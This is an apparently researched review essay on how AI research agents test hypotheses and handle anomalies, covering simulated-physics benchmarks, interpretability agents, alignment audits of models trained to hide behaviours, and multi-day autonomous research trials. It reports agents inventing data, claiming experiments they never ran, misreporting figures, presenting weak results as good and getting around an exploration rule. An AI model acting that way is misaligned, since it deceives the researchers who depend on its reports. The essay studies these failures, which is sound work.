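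We can learn less from the trial about anomalies. It was partly meant to test whether agents notice them and reject attractive but false hypotheses, but the published results count only the rules found. They don't show what Albert did after a result that contradicted its expectations. The scoring also has no penalty for false rules, so an agent that found three real rules and made up two more would score the same as one that reported only the three real ones.

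Rowstron and Chadha conclude that the strongest models deserve serious testing on research problems, but a more elaborate scaffold does not automatically help. In a second trial, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into a good material using few experiments. Access to code brought surprisingly little benefit overall. With code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4, and it often wrote searches too large for the time available. A code tool can therefore do harm through oversized searches as well as through the early settling that Zheng and colleagues suspected.

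### When nobody sets the question

Most of these tests tell the agent to look for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told agents only to explore freely and report what they learned. The agents could push, throw and build things in a simulated room of balls and boxes. Fourteen versions of the room had one altered law each, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly and supported all its claims with experiments.

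GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models made none. The zeros are partly due to the strict standard. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but the judge, another language model, found unsupported claims in all of Claude's reports.

In one room, a steady force pushes the red ball north but pauses for ten seconds whenever the agent pushes or throws anything. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, postponed the collision test it had planned, measured the delay, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again in a similar way but continued with its planned tests, which is a clear case of evidence non-uptake.

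When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so not knowing what to look for was only part of the problem. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because the agent stopped after about 40.

### Choosing a test that could fail

An agent can also protect a hypothesis before any contrary result exists, by running only tests it expects the hypothesis to pass. In a 1960 study of this habit, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to see if those fitted too. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people guessed the rule correctly the first time, and 21 did so eventually.

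A typical first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". The table shows what a player with that hypothesis would learn from three tests, first under Wason's rule and then under a narrower one.

| Triple | Fits the hypothesis? | Hidden rule: any increasing numbers | Hidden rule: even numbers that go up by two, none above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | "Yes": hypothesis survives | "No": hypothesis refuted |
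| 1, 2, 3 | No | "Yes": hypothesis refuted | "No": hypothesis survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | "No": hypothesis survives | "No": hypothesis survives |

The first triple is a confirming test, since the player expects a yes. Under Wason's rule, every such test gets a yes, so a player who runs only confirming tests never learns that the hypothesis is too narrow. The other two are falsifying tests, since the hypothesis excludes them. They can refute the hypothesis but may not, as 6, 4, 2 shows. The last column shows that a confirming test can refute a hypothesis that is too broad, as the psychologists Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. A preference for confirming tests is therefore a fault mainly when the hypothesis is too narrow.

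In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models play Wason's game, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. The ratios they report imply that between 12% and 42% of each model's tests were falsifying. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule most often, in 73% of games, and 40% of its tests were falsifying. The people in Wason's study whose first announced rule was correct ran 1.79 falsifying tests for each confirming one, while every model ran fewer falsifying tests than confirming ones.

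Models that ran more falsifying tests generally found the rule more often, but other factors also mattered. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of games, up from 33%, even though its share of falsifying tests fell from 33% to 12%.

The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. One was to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The other was to reverse some property of the last triple. Among the six models with extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56%. The other models benefited little, and the two-rule instruction made them slightly worse.

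Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed when told to think in opposites. After training, the models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. They also improved at a different game, where the task is to find out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model got better at correcting its own mathematics, and its final accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 33% to 60%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, which could be chance.

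*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's game with words, partly because the game is probably in models' training data. A player might see the names of three vertebrates and have to discover that the category is "animal". GPT-5.2 Chat used falsifying tests 73% of the time and won 75% of its games. Models without extended reasoning used them 18–34% of the time and won at most 41%. In this design the first guess is likely to be too narrow, which is the situation where falsifying tests help.

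Advising agents to try to falsify their hypotheses may help less in richer worlds. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* includes trials of Popper, a scaffold that runs tests designed to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent submits. On NewtonBench, Popper raised the scores of the two Gemini models by about seven points and left Muse-Glimmer-30B's unchanged. On a benchmark about enzyme reactions, it raised one model's accuracy by 11 points and lowered another's by 17.

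### Worlds where the instruments always work

Simulated instruments don't break, so apart from random noise, a surprising reading in an invented world always means the agent has the law wrong. In the laboratories Dunbar's group studied, nearly half of the surprises that scientists followed up did not recur. An agent that abandoned its hypothesis at every surprise could do well in many of these simulated worlds but badly in a laboratory.

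Adding noise makes the worlds only a little more realistic, though even a very small amount cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy on NewtonBench by 12–16%. Random noise averages out when an agent repeats a measurement, but a miscalibrated instrument gives the same wrong reading each time. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds contain no such faults.

Players in *FALSIFYBENCH* sometimes got false readings by accident, because each model also refereed its own games and most referees were right only 85–95% of the time. These errors had no clear effect on whether the player won. This suggests that agents can cope with occasional false readings, but the evidence is weak because Bertolazzi and colleagues checked only one test and one guess per game.

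An agent can also produce an artifact when its instruments work properly. In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for claiming altered laws that did not exist or for explaining ordinary motion without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, decided a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled farther on it after equal pushes. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

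The instruments in these worlds have no faults, so an agent that finds an altered law has not shown that it could tell a new law from a broken sensor. The successes are therefore weaker evidence about laboratory work than the failures, because blaming noise without checking would be a mistake in a laboratory too.

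## Agents that study neural networks: what happens when an explanation does not fit

In the invented worlds, the researchers wrote the laws, so they could tell whether an agent had found them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained neural network works by describing what its parts do, seldom have a known answer to check against. A part may be a neuron, which is a single unit whose output, or activation, rises for some inputs. It may also be a feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, or a circuit, which is a group of parts that carry out a task together. An agent starts with inputs that strongly activate the part, proposes a description such as "dogs on grass", tests it on new inputs, and revises it if the activations don't match. An anomaly is an input that fits the description but doesn't activate the part, or one that activates the part but doesn't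 fit the description.

### One underwater image

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA studies networks that process images, and it was built on GPT-4V, which OpenAI has long since replaced. It often begins with the 15 images from a large collection that activate a neuron most. It then writes a short program that generates new images or edits existing ones, for example by replacing a dog with a lion, and measures the neuron's response. It repeats this until it is ready to submit a description.

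The researchers built 85 artificial neurons to check the descriptions against known answers. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53% of comparisons, so MAIA did about as well as the expert on these simple concepts.

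Rott Shaham and colleagues also describe a failure they call confirmation bias. MAIA sometimes generated an image that activated a neuron more strongly than any in the collection, then treated the neuron as specific to that image. In their example, it generated one underwater scene, gave an overly specific description, and stopped. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* separates two faults, wrongly confirming an initial hypothesis and drawing conclusions from minimal evidence. The underwater case is closer to the second, since MAIA accepted a surprising result too quickly rather than dismissing it.

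As in Wason's number game, exposing the mistake required a test outside the description, in this case a scene above water. More underwater scenes would not have exposed it. The score that the researchers used for real neurons might also miss this fault, because a description scores well when the images that match it produce high activations. A narrow description that covers only the strongest trigger can therefore score well.

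As a partial remedy, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen MAIA's hypotheses, to describe the images. This makes it harder for MAIA's expectations to influence how the images are interpreted, but MAIA still chooses the tests and decides when to stop. The image generators also sometimes draw something other than what MAIA requested, which has led it to wrong conclusions.

MAIA was more careful when its instructions included a rival explanation. One task was to decide whether neurons responded to a breed of dog or to the background that usually appeared with that breed. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different settings, and if the top images shared a background, it tested the background too. A classifier that used only the 22 neurons MAIA judged reliable reached 83.7% accuracy on images with new backgrounds, compared with 75.7% for one that used 22 neurons a standard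 statistical method chose from the same data.

Later systems try to build in some of this care. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that reconsiders its first explanation in light of the model's observed behaviour. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose competing hypotheses about a feature and test them with control prompts. MAIA's basic loop is also still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) prompts a MAIA-style agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results and to stop when confident, with a limit of 25 rounds. Stopping when confident is a weak rule here because this design is known to stop too soon.

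Testing explanations doesn't always improve them. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a review of explanations for 50 features in Google's Gemma 2, in which 38% had a clear fault. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the input when the feature concerned the model's next output. The researchers then built an agent that could test and refine explanations, but it only matched the scores of Delphi, an existing tool that runs no such tests. Human experts scored lower than both, so the scores may not measure how good an explanation is.

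### When the published answer is doubtful

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested an agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses, and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's description of the component matched the published one.

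The agent did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret in one pass. The one-pass version could not follow up anomalies, so following them up brought no measurable benefit here. Haklay and colleagues argue that the scoring ignores the quality of the investigation. The extra experiments may also have taught the agent little.

In some cases the published answer may have been wrong. Researchers have described one component of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the published label loses marks for reporting the mismatch and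 gains them for explaining it away.

The agent could also have known some answers beforehand. Without running any experiments, Claude listed the components and roles of a well-known circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out whether the agent relied on this knowledge, the researchers replaced each experimental result with a mixture:

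(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result.

Accuracy changed little until *α* passed 0.7, then fell sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the data. Up to 0.7, the agent may have recovered the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

Haklay and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the network's predictions. Each head has one part that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each part separately and calculate

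distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions change. They then score a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are closer to their own group than to others. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. Even the experts' categories have blurred edges by this measure, so an agent will often find a component that only partly fits its label.

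An evaluator also has to check that the agent ran the experiments it reports. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. This kind of inflated success also appears in the automated papers.

### A bug mistaken for a breakthrough

The interpretability company Goodfire used agents in its own research for several months and reported the lessons in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). The company says the agents were biased toward optimism and tended to interpret bugs as breakthroughs, which it calls "eureka"-ing. An agent would make a mistake that produced an obviously flawed result, such as 100% accuracy, and accept the result at face value. Similarly, Trehan and Chopra's agent took an error of exactly zero as support for its hypothesis.

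Such a score can come from a coding mistake. Suppose an agent trains a small classifier to tell from a network's activations whether a sentence is true, using equal numbers of true and false sentences. By mistake, its code pastes the answer into each sentence before the network reads it, so the classifier can be right every time just by detecting the pasted word. The agent could expose the leak by shuffling the answers before they are pasted in and rerunning the experiment. Accuracy would stay at 100% instead of falling to about 50%, as it would without the leak.

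Goodfire also reports that some agents invented data when a bug blocked them, and that some presented poor results as good ones. One described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on a task with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

Goodfire attributes the optimism to a difference between research and software development. A programming agent can run tests to check whether its code works, but no such test can show whether a null result is final or a surprising result is real. The company recommends using a second agent as a critic, during or after the experiment, and gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code. Goodfire also suspects that agents leave many promising leads unexplored because they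 lack guidance on when a surprise is worth pursuing.

Goodfire's account is based on practitioners' experience, not a controlled study. It is useful for identifying mistakes to test for, but Goodfire does not count how often each one occurred or measure how much critics help. The company expects many of these faults to disappear as base models improve.

### Telling evidence and the wrong hypothesis

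Alignment audits come closer to measuring how often agents follow up anomalies. In these tests, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an agent tries to discover it, sometimes with interpretability tools. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can recognise when the agent has received a strong clue.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, reports that one agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%, but this need not mean that any agent became readier to abandon a hypothesis. If each run has an independent 13% chance, four runs will include at least one success

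1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%

of the time. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same test, which may have raised both figures. Neither one measures failure with the evidence in hand, because an unsuccessful agent may never have found the evidence.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, come closer to separating the two. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it has learned not to admit. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, can submit ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In the following cases, an additional tool supplied a relevant clue:

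| Hidden behaviour | Clue from the tool | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government | Found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs |
| Hardcoding test answers into programs and presenting them as full solutions | Features related to the input and output formats of programming contests | Asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed it |
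| Becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on | Summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm | Took it for sycophancy, and missed it |

The clue about regulation clearly helped, since agents without it found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs. But eight of the 16 runs with the tool still failed, even though it returned a fixed list of features for each model. Sheshadri and colleagues report the pattern for the other two behaviours without a count. They also give no overall rate at which agents had revealing evidence and still reached the wrong hypothesis, so the best available figure is that 50% failure rate, for one behaviour in one model.

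Stubbornness can't fully explain these failures, because an agent with ten guesses could keep its favourite hypothesis and still list the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that agents easily recognise support for a given hypothesis but struggle to think of the right one. Wiemann and colleagues found the same difficulty in their invented worlds. The clues also look plainer in hindsight. A feature about programming contests suggests cheating on tests only to someone who already suspects it. The failure is clearer with the summaries of rising enthusiasm, which stated the behaviour outright.

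Sheshadri and colleagues give another reason in the blog post that accompanied the benchmark: an agent may observe the hidden behaviour and treat it as incidental. All language models have quirks, so an agent has to decide which ones need an explanation.

Agents sometimes did worse with more evidence. Those that received summaries from Petri, a tool that runs automated test conversations, found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. These results come from a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better.

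### A "legal text" feature that responds to recipes

Most interpretability work has no planted answer to check an explanation against. The explanations are also approximate, so some exceptions are normal, and an agent can easily dismiss them as noise. Some exceptions never reach the agent. MAIA's first step shows only the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, and the feature tool in *AuditBench* discards places in the text where the active features do not share a theme. That filter makes a long list usable, but it may also remove features that fit no existing category.

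Consider an invented feature in a language model. Its 20 strongest examples all come from contracts and statutes, so an agent labels it "legal text". The agent then tests the label on 1,000 passages and counts the feature as active when it passes a set threshold:

| Passages | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 500 | 475 |
| Recipes | 10 | 3 |
| Everything else | 490 | 10 |

The label is right for 475 legal passages, 7 recipes and 480 others, which makes it 96.2% accurate. Explaining the recipes perfectly would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so an agent that aims for a high score has almost no reason to investigate them. The agent could also remove the exceptions by raising the threshold.

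The agent should instead notice that the feature is active for 30% of recipes but only 2% of other non-legal text. Three recipes are too few to draw a conclusion from, so it tries 20 new ones and finds the feature active for six. If recipes were like other non-legal text, the feature would be active for six or more out of 20 only about twice in a million trials. Chance is no longer a reasonable explanation, but the result could still be an artifact, for example if the recipes come from web pages with copyright notices at the bottom.

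The feature may also represent a broader concept, such as step-by-step requirements, which both contracts and recipes contain. Or the label may use the wrong unit of description. The network might represent legal text through a combination of several features, and this one might also belong to a different combination that represents recipes. In that case no label for the single feature will be quite right. The following tests would help to separate the explanations:

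| Test | Noise or artifact | Broader concept: requirements | Wrong unit: part of a combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run new recipes with any legal notices removed | Activity falls to about 2% | Activity continues | Activity continues |
| Rewrite the active recipes as stories about the same dishes, without instructions | No activity beyond the usual 2% | Activity stops | Activity may continue |
| Try furniture instructions and the rules of games | Little activity | Strong activity | Little activity, unless they share the combination |
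| Try legal text that requires nothing, such as the history of a court | Strong activity | Little activity | Activity may continue |
| Suppress the feature and have the network continue contracts and recipes | Only the contracts get worse | Both get worse | Little change until the agent also suppresses the other features in the combination |

No single row is decisive. Suppressing a feature may have little effect because another feature has the same function, and a feature may respond to two unrelated subjects without being part of a combination. The tests are still easy to run, and each explanation predicts a different overall pattern of results.

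An agent could also relabel the feature "legal and instructional text" without running any of those tests. The new label fits all the data so far, but the agent is explaining the recipes away unless it tests what the label predicts about furniture instructions. If the feature stays inactive on those instructions, the agent could add another exception, as Le Verrier kept adjusting Vulcan's orbit. It would have to stop adjusting the description and examine several features together to discover that the single feature was the wrong thing to label, which is a conceptual revision.

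## Frontier agents given open research questions for days: giving up too early

An agent that keeps adding exceptions to a label holds on to its hypothesis for too long. An agent can also drop a hypothesis too early, after a test too weak to count against it. In terms of the Duhem-Quine problem, an agent blames the test without checking when it explains a result away, and the hypothesis when it gives up too early. Dunbar's molecular biologists were less likely to give up early, because they usually suspected the method first and then followed up.

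Short tasks rarely show agents giving up too early, because there is no time to return to a dropped idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days.

### Shadow evaluations

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. Its authors then review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can safely have full web access because it can't look up the unpublished answer or remember it from training. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, so they can recognise a poor experiment that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

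The usual alternatives are weaker for this purpose. A benchmark with automatic scoring needs a fixed measure of success, so it can't test whether an agent chooses the right thing to measure. Peer review can handle open questions but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and publicise only the ones reviewers accept.

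The researchers took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

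Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments on rented processors, and a 120-hour deadline. People extended the deadline by 24 hours after both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". They also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research.

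David Africa rejected the personality paper, scoring it 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen rejected the detector paper with a 1. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. So the agents started well, but went wrong when results contradicted those hypotheses.

### Six approaches in fourteen hours

The detector was for TabPFN and similar networks, which fill in missing labels in a table. For example, such a network could take past patients' records with diagnoses and new patients' records without them, and predict the missing diagnoses in one pass. If the new patients come from a different population, which is called distribution shift, its predictions may get worse. A hospital using the network may not notice for months, because the true diagnoses arrive late.

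The agent had to design an alarm that uses the labelled old records, the unlabelled new ones and the network's internal activity, and that ignores harmless shifts, such as a change in the scale of a measurement. The agent also had to explain why its method suited this kind of network better than an ordinary classifier.

The agent's instructions were to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent can start) judged the exploration sufficient. The agent considered six approaches, including one based on which old records the network attends to. It dropped all six within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, and never changed its approach again. It decided to write a paper about a negative result and revised it through ten rounds of review, each of which ended in another "Weak Reject". It submitted the final version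 with 59% of its model credits unused.

Kirgis and colleagues summarise the agent's argument as a claim that no such detector could exist. Nguyen's review describes two more specific claims, which deserve different verdicts. The first is that nobody can detect pure concept shift, in which the records look the same as before but their relation to the labels has changed, for instance because doctors have redefined a disease. This is true, but it can be shown without an experiment. Without the new labels, a detector receives the same kind of input whether or not the relation has changed, so it can't raise the alarm more often in one case than in the other.

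The paper also claimed that when the records themselves change, looking inside the network gives no advantage over methods that use only its predictions. The evidence for this empirical claim was that a handful of signals had failed. Nguyen called the step from those failures to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

Nguyen also wrote that, from experience in the field, these signals do not work, so the agent was probably right to reject each of them. Its mistake was to treat their failure as evidence about every other signal when it had the time and money to try more.

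The agent was more careful with a later surprise. When a replication on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The agent was right to check for an artifact, but this result threatened a conclusion it had already reached. It did not scrutinize the small tests behind that conclusion as closely.

### How little a weak test can rule out

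Kirgis and colleagues fault both agents for rejecting hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and underpowered tests. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect that is really there. Suppose that a new detector really does beat the old one on 70% of datasets, and an agent compares the two on ten datasets. If the detectors were equally good, the new one would still win eight or more comparisons about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm below the customary 5%, the agent has to require nine wins. The probability that the better detector achieves this is

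10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.15.

The test will miss the improvement 85% of the time. It will also fail 99% of the time if there is no improvement, so a failure barely helps to tell the two cases apart. An agent that gave the new detector a 50% chance of being better should lower that, after a failed test, only to

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) = 0.46.

With 40 datasets, the new detector would need 26 wins and would get them 81% of the time. A failure would then lower the agent's confidence from 50% to about 17%, which is a good reason to move on.

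Repeating the weak test on other ideas doesn't solve the problem. If an agent tested six detectors this good on ten datasets each, all six would fail 38% of the time, assuming the tests were independent.

Weak tests did extra harm because both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so every hasty rejection moved them to a less interesting one. Africa noticed the hypotheses becoming narrower as the agent discarded them. The personality agent also accepted ideas too hastily. It had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but when the first gave some basic positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

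Bigger tests would have improved both papers, but they would not have established the detector paper's general claim, because even a perfect test of six signals can't rule out a seventh.

### Accurate figures and an overstated conclusion

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, looking for inflated success, a common fault of the earlier automated paper writers. They found no case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting an experiment to support a more attractive conclusion. If anything, the agents did the reverse, starting with marketable claims and giving them up for negative results. The personality agent tested a rival method with an equal training budget and reported the result, which overturned its paper's main claim.

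This surprised the researchers. Before the runs, they had surveyed their collaborators. Seven of eleven expected an agent to select favourable results, and four expected it to misreport an experiment.

Some of the credit belongs to the scaffold. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases in which they invented or misrepresented results. Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent, by contrast, had relied on summaries.

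The agent's figures were accurate, but its claim that a network's internals give no advantage went well beyond its data. Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the task was meant to require. Kirgis and colleagues reserve that term for papers that deceive the reviewer with an unsupported claim. They acknowledge, however, that the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged them to turn failed attempts into a finding.

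### Criticism answered with caveats

Each agent could get criticism from a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. For example, the last self-review of the detector paper included Nguyen's main point, that a null result for six hand-designed statistics does not show there is no advantage.

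The agents usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a qualification, leaving the data and the plan much the same. That is reasonable when nobody can improve the evidence, but these agents could have run larger experiments or tried new signals. Africa found the prose so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done, and Nguyen thought the detector paper sometimes overstated its limitations.

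A qualification is also weak evidence that an agent has taken a criticism seriously, because models add qualifications for other reasons. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines models' rewrites of researchers' papers. Claude Opus 5.5 softened between 3% and 15% of the researchers' claims, depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all added qualifications that the study classes as ungrounded.

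The reviews listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents had trouble telling which mattered most, giving them similar weight. When the most lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although every other reviewer was less favourable. Better reviewers might help, but the experiment can't show how good these were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as a good one.

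### Local and project-level backtracking

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backtracking. An agent backtracks locally when it returns to an earlier step of the same plan, for example to fix its code and rerun an experiment. It backtracks at the project level when it discards the plan and looks for a different answer to the question.

The agents were good at local backtracking. They ran hundreds of experiments, added robustness checks when a reviewer asked for them, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But they did not restart the project, however bad the reviews were. For the detector agent, restarting would have meant abandoning the negative paper on the second day and spending the remaining time on new kinds of signal.

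The scaffold let both agents make a fresh start by launching subagents that knew nothing about the failed approaches. The agents often used subagents for other work, but rarely for this. The personality agent came closest after people extended the deadline by 24 hours, when it spent nine hours testing a new method. The test failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and finished. Without the extension, it might never have tried the method.

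The agents could check the clock and their budgets at any time, and often did. One still declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about research from people, who work far more slowly.

Agents sometimes stop before they have any result to react to. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max stated a hypothesis and what would falsify it, then stopped after about 65 seconds without writing any code. It reported that it was ready for its next instruction. This looks more like a habit from conversation, where a person would reply, than a judgment about the hypothesis.

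### A second model and a dispute over the cause

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to find out whether the problem came from OpenClaw or Claude. Whenever the agent stopped with time and credits left, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

The new agent again ran underpowered experiments, contributed nothing novel and ended with a negative result. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported the failure honestly. It also found and used a dataset with a real distribution shift, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

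This agent used its resources in nearly the opposite way to the Claude agent. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. Kirgis and colleagues count both patterns as poor awareness of resources. The difference matters for the question of giving up too early, because this agent kept looking for longer and still had too little money left for a convincing test. Nguyen's published review covers only the Claude paper, so the judgment of the second paper is the research team's.

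The researchers disagree about why the agents failed to recover. Their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity, short-sightedness, and "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of a conclusion. Giving a fresh agent the six failed results without the draft paper could help separate these explanations. If it proposed good new approaches, the first agent was probably locked in. If it didn't, a lack of creativity would be the better explanation.

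The scaffold may still be part of the cause. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent a long time designing neural networks. After some quick gains, it proposed plausible variations that almost never helped, and it recovered only when the researchers expanded what it could do. Its preference for small, safe changes appeared to come mainly from the workflow. The paper proposes testing whether reserving part of the budget for ambitious hypotheses would help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who think a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems Kirgis and colleagues found.

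Kirgis and colleagues had tried to improve their own scaffold. After two pilot runs, they asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to revise it to prevent the same failures. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. The rule about exploring for 48 hours also came from the pilots, and the agents got around it.

The evidence is also thin because it comes from only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Africa's review includes a side comment that the agent's paper misses the point of the human one, a comment an outside reviewer would have had no reason to make. The low scores probably don't depend on this, because the AI reviewers, which had not worked on the questions, raised many of the same objections.

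The team's expectations could also have influenced how it read the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the analysis took more than a hundred hours, and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. They also released the full logs for the project whose human paper is now public.

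### Fifteen directions from working scientists

A larger study covers more fields and newer models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for ideas that nobody had yet published for following up their own papers. The 15 ideas covered subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each idea, the scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. The agents saw these conditions, so they knew what the graders would look for.

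Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, 135 in total. They had no time limit, and the scaffold restarted them up to five times if they stopped before they judged the work complete. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, checking the paper against its code and logs.

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table gives the number of submissions out of 15, except in the last row.

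| Base model | Passed every integrity check | Reported numbers that contradict the evidence | Claimed work that was not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (45 submissions) | 0 | 38 | 32 |

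The first column is a harsh measure, since a single failed item fails the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own work, so the grades may have been biased towards OpenAI, which took the top two places. But such a bias can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did so much better than Claude Opus 5. Honest reporting seems to have improved in the newest models, though all of them still fell short of the scientists' standard.

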